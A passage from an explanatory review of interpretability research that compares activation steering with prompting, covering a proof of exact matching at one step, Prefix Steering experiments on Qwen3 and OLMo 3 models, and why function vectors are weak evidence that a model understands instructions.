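For example, suppose two tokens have scores of 3 and 2 and values of 10 and 0. Adding a token with a score of 5 and a value of 2 gives an output of $(30 + 0 + 10)/10 = 4$. Changing the second token's score to 7 and its value to $10/7$ instead also gives $(30 + 10)/10 = 4$.

Steering changes a token's activation, from which the model computes both the token's score and its value. If some change to the activation affects the score but not the value, one can set the two separately, so an exact match is possible. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector always exists under this condition.

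The proof assumes that the activations of all the other tokens, and the activation at the position whose output is being compared, are the same in both cases. In a real model, an added token changes the activations of later tokens in the following layers, and may then change the words the model writes. The theorem therefore covers one step of the computation and doesn't imply that a steering vector can replace a prompt for a whole answer.

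Even with the rest of the context fixed, a vector that matches the prompt at one position may not match it at another, because attention scores depend on the query at the attending position. Changing the query in most directions preserves the match. In the other directions, the error grows at most in proportion to the size of the change. Matching is harder when the prompt is longer or when more tokens are steered, because each extra token can add a direction in which the match fails. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern.

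### Steering only the first token

The theory led Zhu and Zhu to try Prefix Steering, which adds a steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few positions, and then lets the model continue without it. They compared this with steering throughout the answer in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or in plain text.

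Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and reduced accuracy on other questions less. In one example, steering only the last token of a request for instructions to make a dangerous drug led the model to begin with "Sorry" and refuse. Ordinary prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Prompting was perhaps weaker on plain-text answers because the models tend to box mathematical answers and an instruction alone doesn't fully overcome that tendency.

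Such a brief change could last in at least two ways. Once the model has written "Sorry", that word makes a refusal more probable without any further steering, just as "Okay" made careful reasoning more probable in Olmo 3. Later tokens can also keep attending to the changed activation, as they would to a soft prompt. The second explanation seems more natural for the format of a final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning, but the wording of the reasoning could also carry the effect. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the two explanations. One could test them by giving an unsteered model the steered model's opening words or reasoning and checking whether it finishes in the same way.

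### Why a task vector is not proof of understanding

The working definition of an instruction requires dependence on meaning and extension to new requests, but the procedure for finding a function vector tests for neither. It starts from prompts that already worked, averages out the differences between them, and keeps the attention heads that raise the probability of the right answer. If a model had only learned that any text with "country" and "capital" in it tends to precede the name of a capital, the procedure could still find a vector, and adding it to "Egypt" could still produce "Cairo".

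A stricter test would change the meaning with a small edit, such as asking for a country's largest city instead of its capital. The closest experiments are the paired instructions about animals and the comparison between capitals and currencies. They show that the internal representation differs between tasks, but the keywords in the prompts differ too. A test that kept the same keywords but changed the relation between them, such as asking which country a given capital belongs to, would do more to rule out keywords as the explanation.

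Function vectors also depend so much on format that it is hard to see them as representing a general idea of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that, for the same concept, the vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. Some attention heads represented the concept more consistently across formats, but they were mostly not the heads that drive performance on the task. A model may therefore have an abstract representation of a concept and still perform the task by other means.

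The internal evidence is thinnest for the second condition, new requests, because most of these studies use familiar tasks such as naming capitals or antonyms. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) compared twelve such tasks with variants that apply an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. In twelve pretrained models, demonstrations of a familiar task moved the activations steadily towards that task's vector, but demonstrations of the variants left them nearly at right angles to all the familiar vectors. The evidence account predicts the first result if each vector represents a known source and each demonstration makes one source more probable. The second result suggests that models don't represent these unfamiliar tasks as a mixture of the familiar ones, so studying a vector for naming capitals reveals little about how a model would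 handle a request it has never seen.
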